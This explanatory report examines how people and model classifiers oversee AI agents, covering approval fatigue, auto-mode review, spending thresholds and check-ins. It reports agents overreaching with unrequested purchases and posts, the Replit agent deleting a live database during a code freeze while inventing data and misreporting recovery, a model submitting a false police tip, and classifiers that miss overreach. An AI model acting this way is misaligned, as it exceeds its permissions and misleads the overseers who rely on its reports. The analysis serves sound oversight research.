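A low catch rate can make a gate barely worth having. The earlier example assumed that 5% of held orders are mistakes that would cost $800 each, an average of $40 per held order. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. Each review prevents an average of $5.44 in losses if the manager catches 13.6% of mistakes, but only $2 if the manager catches 5%, which just covers the cost of the review.

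### An experiment with three ways to give permission

Yan's experiment, also from August 2026, is closer to the example company's situation because it includes purchases. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and follow-up work in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

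One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, the model Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

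| | Approve each action | Review by a model | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

User-written rules gave the least protection of the three methods, even though people write them calmly and in advance. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than review by a model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People completed most of the required actions in all three groups.

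The main reason is that most rules sent the decision back to the participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133. If they had approved such requests only as often as the first group did, this design would have stopped about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than approval of each action did.

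No assigned task required private information, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" rather than "never" for that category. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable way to keep their options open, but it didn't protect them later.

Small purchases show the same pattern. When people approved each action, 35% accepted an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy and 32% accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. Among people who had written rules and received the request, 61% accepted each purchase. A $500 gate would have let both purchases through without review.

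The experiment doesn't show why the third group approved more. The designs differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and which requests they saw. The approval rates in the last row of the table are especially hard to compare, because people who had chosen "never" or "allow" didn't receive those requests. Some people in the third group may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

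Recruitment was also a problem, because Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then added more people to the rules group alone. The gap between rules and approval of each action was 25.0 points in the original random sample, so the later recruits don't explain it, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules. Nobody's real money or data was at stake. Because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, some participants may simply have thought insurance was a good idea.

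People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so a company can't judge how well it is protected by how confident its managers feel.

The catch rates in these experiments vary a lot. Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged requests to send files and take other actions, provide a third figure:

| Experiment | Wrong actions among the requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
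| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The catch rate was lowest where wrong actions were rarest. Rarity is a plausible cause, because people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to keep looking, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Most requests at a real gate are probably fine, so the lowest of the three catch rates may be the most realistic.

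### Habit, hurry and unclear prompts

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months, so they can show changes that experiments lasting a few minutes can't. This kind of review resembles a check-in more than a value gate, since the reviewer reads a finished piece of work.

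Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Another explanation is that the agents improved, in which case approving more of their code was sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. But a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the date did, which fits habit better than improvement. Habit and improvement probably both played a part.

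Programmers describe the habit themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
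| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third had three hours to deliver a piece of work and planned to just test the result without reading anything.

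These are people's own accounts, and Salerno and colleagues think the reported share who have become less careful is probably too low. Participation was also voluntary, so the sample may over-represent people with strong opinions about permissions. But the answers suggest that people still pay attention and give some requests more of it than others. Around three quarters said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

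Careful reading doesn't help much if the request is unclear. In the survey, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run the script setup.py authorises whatever code the script contains.

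### A model in which more review makes things worse

Sending more requests to a person could reduce safety if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cut-off go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a person. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the software scores it too low or the person approves it.

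In the model, the person's catch rate depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

*r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the person's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C*. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, and the formula doesn't include any recovery. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

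Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult to judge, and varied the cut-off:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

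In each case, safety is highest when the software escalates some requests to a person but not all of them. Escalating more requests helps up to a point, because the person catches dangers that the software would have missed. Beyond that point, the additional requests are mostly harmless, and reviewing them leaves the person less attention for the dangerous ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue in this model and simulated its effects without measuring any real reviewer. A peak below 100% follows almost directly from the formula. The percentages also depend on one person's judgement of which actions were dangerous. When three versions of a language model, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict, labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. The cautious version labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

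The model's assumption that fresh reviewers never make a mistake is also generous. In Anthropic's test, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The test supports the idea that the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate, but it suggests that the rate starts much lower than the model assumes.

The example company's current gate rarely sends the manager anything, so fatigue shouldn't be a problem. A $50 threshold, however, could hold most of the day's 200 orders. A reviewer like Turan's, with a capacity of 25, would then be at the minimum catch rate for more than half the day, which is one reason to set the threshold according to the reviewer's capacity.

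### Letting a model review instead

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of this reviewing to another model. File reads and edits within the project go ahead without review, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

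If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, auto mode hands over to a person, or stops the program if the agent is running where nobody can answer.

Anthropic tested the two passes on actions from its own employees' sessions. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

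In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Approval of one action doesn't extend to the next similar one. A model that reviews purchases could make the same mistake by treating a request for travel plans as consent to buy insurance.

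The case for auto mode rests mainly on the comparison with people. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's vendor showed to the 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. (That comparison included only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of wrongly blocked actions comes from the separate test.)

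Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to just 943. But these testers had also been answering routine prompts, and someone who saw only the few difficult cases might do better.

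Yan's results are less encouraging on that last point. The model sent participants all seven overreaching requests and only three others, but they still approved 46.1% of the overreach cases. This suggests that when a model detects a problem, refusing the action or asking the agent to find another way may protect people more than asking them a yes-or-no question.

The main technical argument against auto mode is that the text of a command doesn't determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning command that deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because a file inside each project defines what "clean" means. A reviewer who sees only the command, whether a person or a model, can't tell which of these it will do.

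Their alternative runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, tells a reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. On one set of tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with this method, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. On another set, in which the researchers hid harmful code inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with this method, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the existing systems. One of the six systems was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these results don't directly measure Anthropic's version. Since August, Anthropic's classifier has received more information about the workspace before some destructive commands.

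This method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. A purchasing agent can't place an order with a supplier, look at the result and then discard it. The closest equivalent is to fill the basket and review the final total and cancellation terms before paying.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. A limit on the agent's access still holds when the reviewer makes a mistake, so the example company should keep its daily cap even if it adds a reviewing model.

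Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review those changes themselves. None of its tests involved buying office supplies. The evidence supports replacing hurried human approval with model review, but it doesn't show that a model does better than an attentive person with time to investigate.

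### What improves review

The simplest improvement is to send people fewer requests. One way is to automatically approve what the agent does inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. It works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. Blanket approval for a whole session also cuts prompts, but it requires trusting the agent with more.

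A middle course is to approve a bounded set of actions once. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes *Conleash*, a system that lets the user set such a boundary and asks again only when the agent exceeds it. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the standard prompts, and all 16 would choose it over a model's decision if the two disagreed. These results show what people prefer, which can differ from what protects them, as Yan's participants demonstrated.

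Yan suggests that software could also learn from repeated decisions. If the manager keeps approving orders from the same supplier, for instance, the software could propose a standing rule for that supplier. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a real preference. The software should therefore ask the manager to confirm any new rule, preferably at a quiet time and with a list of the orders the rule would have let through.

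The remaining requests should describe their effects in plain language. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding the exact details of the action to an ordinary prompt reduced approval of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 43.3%, before reviewers saw any history. A screen that also explained the combined effect raised correct answers about what was happening from 57.1% to 81.7%. But people found this screen more demanding, and they still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. The extra detail is probably worth the effort only if there are few requests.

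Salerno and colleagues also want the prompt to show whether the action can be undone and how. For the example company's subscription, the manager would learn more from "$588 over twelve months, no cancellation" than from "$49 to a software supplier", which is accurate but leaves out the full commitment.

A company can check whether its review process catches mistakes by planting some of its own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this along with breaks, task rotation and reviewing related actions in one batch. The example company could occasionally add a fake wrong order to the manager's queue, with the harness set to discard it whatever the manager decides. If the manager stopped 12 of 20, the true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 80%, an imprecise estimate but far more informative than an approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues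 note that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a company could misuse the results in performance reviews. They argue from earlier research and did not test these measures on agents.

They also argue that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval. A programmer who approves an agent's command usually wants the task finished, and each refusal delays it. Output targets create the same pressure to approve. At the example company, a manager whose department asked for the $740 chairs has a reason to say yes, so someone else should review that order.

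## The same failures under each rule

A manager can only stop a mistake that a rule brings to their attention, and a value gate and a check-in reveal very different mistakes. The comparison below assumes the example company has either the $500 gate or the two-hour check-in, but not both. It also leaves out the $15,000 daily cap for now, because the cap alone would block the largest order.

### Four failures of the purchasing agent

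| Failure | With only the $500 gate | With only the two-hour check-in |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong order for $20,000 | The manager sees it before the company pays | The manager sees it up to two hours after the company has committed the money |
| Needless $60 orders, 25 an hour, all day | Nobody sees them, and the company spends $12,000 | The manager sees them after at most $3,000 |
| A message that falsely tells a supplier its last delivery never arrived | Nobody sees it, because it has no price | The manager sees it after the supplier has received it |
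| A supplier that charges $6 too much per order, used for four weeks | Nobody sees the orders | The manager sees the orders, but each list looks normal |

The gate is clearly better for the $20,000 order, but it gives the manager only one chance to notice the mistake. A manager who misses the needless orders at eleven o'clock can still notice them at one or at three. This matters because reviewers in the experiments caught only about 14% to 60% of wrong actions. If the manager has the same chance of catching the mistake at every look, the expected losses are:

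| Chance of catching the mistake | $20,000 order, with the gate | Day of needless orders, with check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $3,000 |
| 60% | $8,000 | $4,900 |
| 14% | $17,200 | $9,700 |

For example, the $4,900 is 0.6 × $3,000 + 0.24 × $6,000 + 0.096 × $9,000 + 0.064 × $12,000, rounded. The real difference may be smaller, because a $20,000 order from an agent that normally spends $60 is hard to overlook, while needless $60 orders may look normal at every check-in.

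The check-in can also help with the large order. If the supplier accepts cancellations for a 10% fee, a manager who finds the order at eleven can limit the loss to $2,000. But there may be nothing left to recover if the agent has sent $20,000 to the wrong account.

Neither rule stops the false message. By the check-in, the supplier may have sent a replacement or started a dispute with its courier, though the manager can at least phone to correct the mistake. To stop it, the company would need a gate that holds messages to outsiders whatever they cost, or an execution delay long enough for someone to read them.

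The expensive supplier does the most damage relative to how visible it is. Suppose 50 of the 200 daily orders go to this supplier, at $60 for goods that cost $54 elsewhere. The company loses $300 a day, or $6,000 over 20 working days. Each two-hour list contains about a dozen of these orders, and $60 is an ordinary price, so somebody would have to compare suppliers over several weeks to notice the problem.

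A spending limit could prompt that comparison. The agent spends $3,000 a day with this supplier, so a monthly budget of $25,000 per supplier would bring in a manager on the ninth day, after the company had overpaid by about $2,500. But a manager who only confirmed that the goods had arrived, without checking other suppliers' prices, would raise the limit and let the agent carry on.

### The most an agent can spend between check-ins

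Now suppose the company uses the gate, the check-in and the daily cap together. Let *v* be the threshold, *r* the largest number of actions the agent can take in an hour, and *T* the number of hours between check-ins. The agent can take at most *rT* actions before the next check-in. Any action that nobody reviews costs at most *v*, because the gate holds anything more expensive. Unreviewed spending therefore can't exceed *vrT*. It also can't exceed *B*, the amount left in the cumulative budget, so the worst case is the smaller of the two:

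*U = min(vrT, B)*

For the example company, *vrT* is $500 × 25 × 2, or $25,000. At the start of the day, the cap reduces this to $15,000. By one o'clock on a normal day the agent has spent $6,000, so the worst case for the next two hours is $9,000.

This is much more than the $3,000 the agent normally spends in two hours, because the formula assumes that every order is just small enough to avoid the gate. Changing one setting at a time has uneven effects:

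| Change | *vrT* | Worst case at the start of the day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Check in every hour | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Lower the threshold to $100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A fault makes the agent order ten times as fast | $250,000 | $15,000 |

Hourly check-ins improve the worst case only slightly because the cap already prevents most of that loss. They would still halve the loss from needless $60 orders, which never get near the cap.

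The formula holds only if the harness enforces *r*, because the agent's usual pace isn't a limit. A check-in after every *n* orders would limit unreviewed spending to *vn* at any speed, which is also $25,000 when *n* = 50. Under either rule, the gate must check the full commitment, not just the first payment. For trades that can lose more than their price, the formula limits what the agent spends but not what the company loses. It also doesn't cover actions without a price. At 25 actions an hour, the agent could send 50 false messages between check-ins without spending anything.

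### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after its software sent unwanted orders to stock exchanges for about 45 minutes. The software was not an AI agent, but the failure resembles the needless $60 orders, but happened much faster. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

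Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out. A technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old on-off setting, and on the missed server that setting started the old code. Because of a change in 2005, the old code no longer stopped once it had filled a customer's order. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

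The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a gate on single orders would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened.

A cumulative limit would have acted fastest. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected, but no software enforced it. By the end, Knight had about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. If these positions grew steadily, and all in that account, they passed $2 million in about a second. Whether an automatic stop would have worked this well is conjecture. The account also held positions from other sources, so a strict limit might have stopped legitimate trading on ordinary days.

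A check-in two hours after the market opened would have come more than an hour after the orders stopped. But senior staff had already seen the positions building up at the opening, on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A hand-off achieves little if the person who takes over doesn't know how to stop the software.

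The best opportunity for a time-based rule came before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A scheduled check of these emails at nine o'clock might have prevented the whole loss, if the person reading them had understood them.

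Knight had used a count-based rule before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from test data. Knight then made that system stop quoting after a single trade. A router has to make many trades, so it would need a different rule, such as stopping when it has traded more shares than the customer ordered. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

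### The Replit agent's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database containing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, which published its own account. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated his instructions to the agent in eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze and the warnings were only text in the model's context, and SaaStr found that Replit's product had no way to enforce a freeze.

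A deletion has no price, so a gate that checks only prices would not have stopped it. A gate for destructive actions would have held it for approval, and Lemkin would very likely have refused, because he had just banned all changes, provided the request described its effect clearly. SaaStr hadn't realised that its test version and its live app shared one database, so a request to clear "the development database" could have looked harmless. If the software had labelled this database as a test copy, a rule that required approval only for deletions from live systems might not have applied.

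Scheduled check-ins would have found the deletion only after it happened, and Lemkin was already talking to the agent every day. On July 17, the eighth day, before the posts about the deletion, Lemkin complained publicly that the agent was inventing data and reports and lying about a test, according to TechTarget. If finding invented data had automatically suspended the agent's permission to change the database, the deletion probably wouldn't have happened. But this is hindsight, and Lemkin kept using the agent after noticing the problem.

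The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). A manager who relied on the agent's answer would have overestimated the loss and might have given up on recoverable data. Whoever takes over at a check-in should therefore inspect the backups directly.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring earlier versions, and adding a mode that lets the agent plan but not make changes. The separation would have protected the live data even if nobody had been watching. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

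### A false tip to the police

Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page had no description.

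Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The false tip is the same kind of failure as the false message to a supplier. A spending threshold of $500, or even one cent, wouldn't have stopped it.

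Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam, so it had never reached investigators.

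A daily check-in could have revealed the tip the next morning, allowing Anthropic to warn the police more than two months earlier, but it wouldn't have prevented the submission. A gate on every form sent to an outside website would have stopped it if the reviewer had read the text and refused. An execution delay until the next morning could also have stopped it, without requiring anyone to review the form at 11:30 p.m.

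How well either rule would have worked is uncertain, because it depends on how many forms and logs someone would have had to read. A person who reviews thousands of harmless test submissions could easily approve a harmful one by mistake. It might be simpler to make the test software block all forms unless the test needs them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that went to spam, but luck, not oversight, kept it from investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

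### Which rule should come first?

No published experiment appears to compare a value gate with a time-based hand-off on the same agent and the same tasks. The closest research is Yan and colleagues' simulation of switching control between a human and an agent. Constant human control gave the steadiest progress and the best final quality but cost the most to run. Constant agent control cost the least but gave the least steady progress and the worst final quality. The policy that learned when to switch fell between the two. None of these policies used a price threshold or a fixed timer, so the results don't show which rule is better.

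The main argument for starting with a value gate is that it acts before the loss, which matters most when nobody can undo the action. It also costs less. If the gate holds two orders a day and the manager spends two minutes on each, the reviews cost about $4 a day, compared with about $120 a day for a check-in every two hours. Only the held orders have to wait, though a few legitimate ones may lapse if nobody answers.

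A price threshold would have missed three of the four failures in the example and probably all three real cases. This is mostly a problem with using price, not with gates. A gate that also held deletions and messages to outsiders would have covered the database, the police tip and the supplier message, but it takes more of the reviewer's time. If the agent writes to suppliers 40 times a day, approving every message at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, and the reviewer will probably become less careful. The broader gate would still miss the needless $60 orders and the expensive supplier.

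A different advantage of starting with time is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Anthropic's instructions listed several forbidden actions, and the model submitted a form, an action that wasn't on the list. Any gate depends on a similar list or on a number chosen beforehand, but someone who reads the log can notice a strange action that no rule mentions.

Check-ins cause more delay. If the agent pauses for half an hour at eleven, one and three o'clock, it loses 90 minutes of an eight-hour day, and about 37 orders are placed late or not placed that day. Letting it work while the manager reads avoids the delay but risks a few more needless orders.

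Speed explains much of this disagreement. The example company's agent places one order every two or three minutes, so a person who arrives after two hours can still prevent most of a bad day's losses. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, and no realistic schedule of check-ins would have been quick enough once trading began. A fast agent therefore needs an automatic limit on total spending before it needs a person. In the simulation of fifty purchasing agents, a shared budget likewise prevented losses that a delayed stop did not.

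Using both rules seems best for the purchasing agent, with a person stepping in at whichever limit the agent reaches first. The manager would see the $20,000 order immediately and the needless orders within two hours. On these figures, both rules together cost about $124 a day, only $4 more than the check-ins alone, so there is little reason to leave out the gate. The company would still need to approve or delay messages to outsiders and occasionally review its suppliers.

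"Whichever comes first" can also go wrong if the software treats every contact with a person as a hand-off. Suppose the manager approves the $740 chairs at 10:55 and the software restarts the two-hour timer, even though nobody has read the fifty or so small orders that came before. An agent that happened to propose an order over $500 every 110 minutes could then work all day without a check-in. The software should restart the timer only after a person reviews the whole list.

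## How organisations set the numbers

The example company's $500 threshold is invented. A company can calculate its own threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### What a review is worth

Suppose the agent proposes an order worth *v* dollars. A review saves money only if the order is wrong and the reviewer stops it. Let *p* be the chance that the order is wrong, *s* the share of its value that the company would then lose, and *d* the catch rate. On average, the review prevents a loss of *p·s·d·v*. If a review costs *c*, it is worth doing when *p·s·d·v* is greater than *c*. The threshold is the value at which the two are equal:

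*V = c/(p·s·d)*

Suppose a review costs $4. Two minutes of a manager's time account for $2, and the other $2 covers delays and the occasional good order that the manager refuses by mistake. If 1% of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses half its value, and the manager catches 80% of mistakes, a review prevents an average loss of 0.4% of the order's value. The threshold is then $4 ÷ 0.004, or $1,000. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

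| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Only 0.2% of orders are wrong | $5,000 |
| The company can cancel a wrong order for a 10% fee | $5,000 |
| Nobody can recover the money | $500 |
| The manager catches only 13.6% of mistakes | About $5,900 |

So a $500 threshold suits payments that nobody can recover. It would also suit ordinary orders if 2% of them were wrong.

The company can use one threshold for all its refund policies. Since *s·v* is the residual loss, the gate can hold any action whose residual loss is above *c/(p·d)*, which is $500 with these figures. This rule also works for actions without a price, such as the database deletion described earlier.

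The threshold in the last row of the table is higher because a poor reviewer catches fewer mistakes, not because the orders are safer. A $5,000 order with a 1% chance of being wrong still carries an expected loss of $25. If the manager catches so few mistakes, the company should improve the review or restrict what the agent can buy.

Small errors in the threshold cost little. If the right figure is $1,000 and the company chooses $2,000, each order it should have reviewed but didn't costs at most $4 on average. If it chooses $500, each unnecessary review wastes at most $2. But a badly wrong estimate of *p* matters more for the threshold than for check-ins, because an error rate four times as high cuts the threshold to a quarter but only halves the best interval between check-ins.

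### When the averages mislead

The formula assumes that the company can always buy another review for $4. Suppose a busier company has 60 orders a day above $1,000, but its only reviewer can read just 25 carefully. It should rank the orders by expected saving and send the top 25 to the reviewer. If the error rate and refund terms are the same for every order, this means raising the threshold until 25 orders remain.

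If the smallest of those 25 orders is worth $2,500, reviewing it saves $10 on average, so a second reviewer at $4 an order would be worth the cost. Giving all 60 orders to the first reviewer could make things worse, because in Turan's model the catch rate falls as requests pile up.

The chance of a mistake may also rise with the price. A wrong quantity often makes an order unusually large, so large orders contain more than their share of mistakes. Suppose 100 of the example company's last 10,000 orders were wrong. Of the orders above $1,000, 20 were wrong and 80 were correct:

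| Price | Orders | Wrong orders | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 9,900 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Above $1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All orders | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Using the average of 1%, the company would estimate that reviewing a $1,500 order saves $6, when the correct figure of 20% gives a saving of $120. Mistakes may already be common at $600 or $700, so the company should estimate *p* separately for several price bands. In some companies, mistakes could instead be rarer on large purchases, because staff prepare them more carefully and the agent only submits them.

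A loss that could ruin the organisation needs different treatment. A small payroll firm's agent, for example, might send 1,000 transfers of clients' money a year, each for $100,000. One transfer in 100,000 goes to the wrong account and can't be recovered, which would bankrupt the firm. A review that catches 80% of mistakes saves an average of 80 cents per transfer, so by the formula, a $4 review is not worth doing.

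Over a year, however, the firm has about a 1% chance of going bankrupt. Reviewing every transfer would cut this to 0.2% and cost $4,000. If the firm is worth $2 million to its owners, the reviews are worth about $16,000 a year to them. The first calculation was wrong because it included only the loss of the $100,000 and not the loss of the business.

Correcting the loss still leaves an error rate of one in 100,000, which nobody can verify. After *n* actions without an error, the true error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The payroll firm would therefore need 300,000 error-free transfers, or 300 years of work, to support its estimate.

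Economists often allow for ruin by assuming that losing money hurts more the less a person has left. In one standard version, losing a fraction *f* of your wealth counts as −ln(1 − *f*) instead of *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Losing 10% then counts as about 5% more than *f*, losing 90% counts as about 2.6 times *f*, and the figure grows without limit as the loss approaches 100%. A company can use the formula for losses it could easily absorb and set a ceiling above which a person should approve every action, however low the estimated error rate.

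### Payment limits that depend on fraud

European payment rules contain a limit that rises as measured performance improves. When somebody pays online, the bank or other payment provider normally has to apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The rules in force, which are on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, let a provider skip this step for low-risk payments. The largest payment it can exempt depends on its own fraud rate:

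| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, explains that a provider needs a card fraud rate of 0.06% or less to exempt card payments of up to €250. If its rate is 0.10%, it can exempt only payments of up to €100.

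This resembles the threshold formula, in which halving *p* doubles *V*, but the card limits don't follow it exactly. At the highest permitted fraud rate, a €100 payment carries 13 cents of expected fraud and a €250 payment carries 15 cents, but a €500 payment carries only 5. The €500 limit is therefore much stricter than the formula would require. The extra caution would make sense if harm grows faster than the amount stolen.

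The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money. Auditors have to check the figures.

A company could measure its agent's errors by value in the same way. Suppose the example company's agent places 4,000 orders worth a total of $240,000 in a month, and the only mistake is the $3,600 order for gloves. The error rate is 0.025% by number of orders but 1.5% by value.

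Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must analyse each payment in real time and find no sign of trouble, such as unusual spending, malware or a known type of scam. A €90 payment that doesn't fit the customer's habits should therefore go through authentication even if the provider has hardly any fraud.

Another exemption covers remote payments of up to €30. The provider must also limit the payments made since the customer last authenticated, either to €100 in total or to five payments. The €100 limit counts only earlier payments, so under it a customer who keeps spending €30 can make four payments without authenticating. At the fifth, the earlier payments come to €120, and the customer must authenticate. Contactless payments in shops have a similar rule, with limits of €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row.

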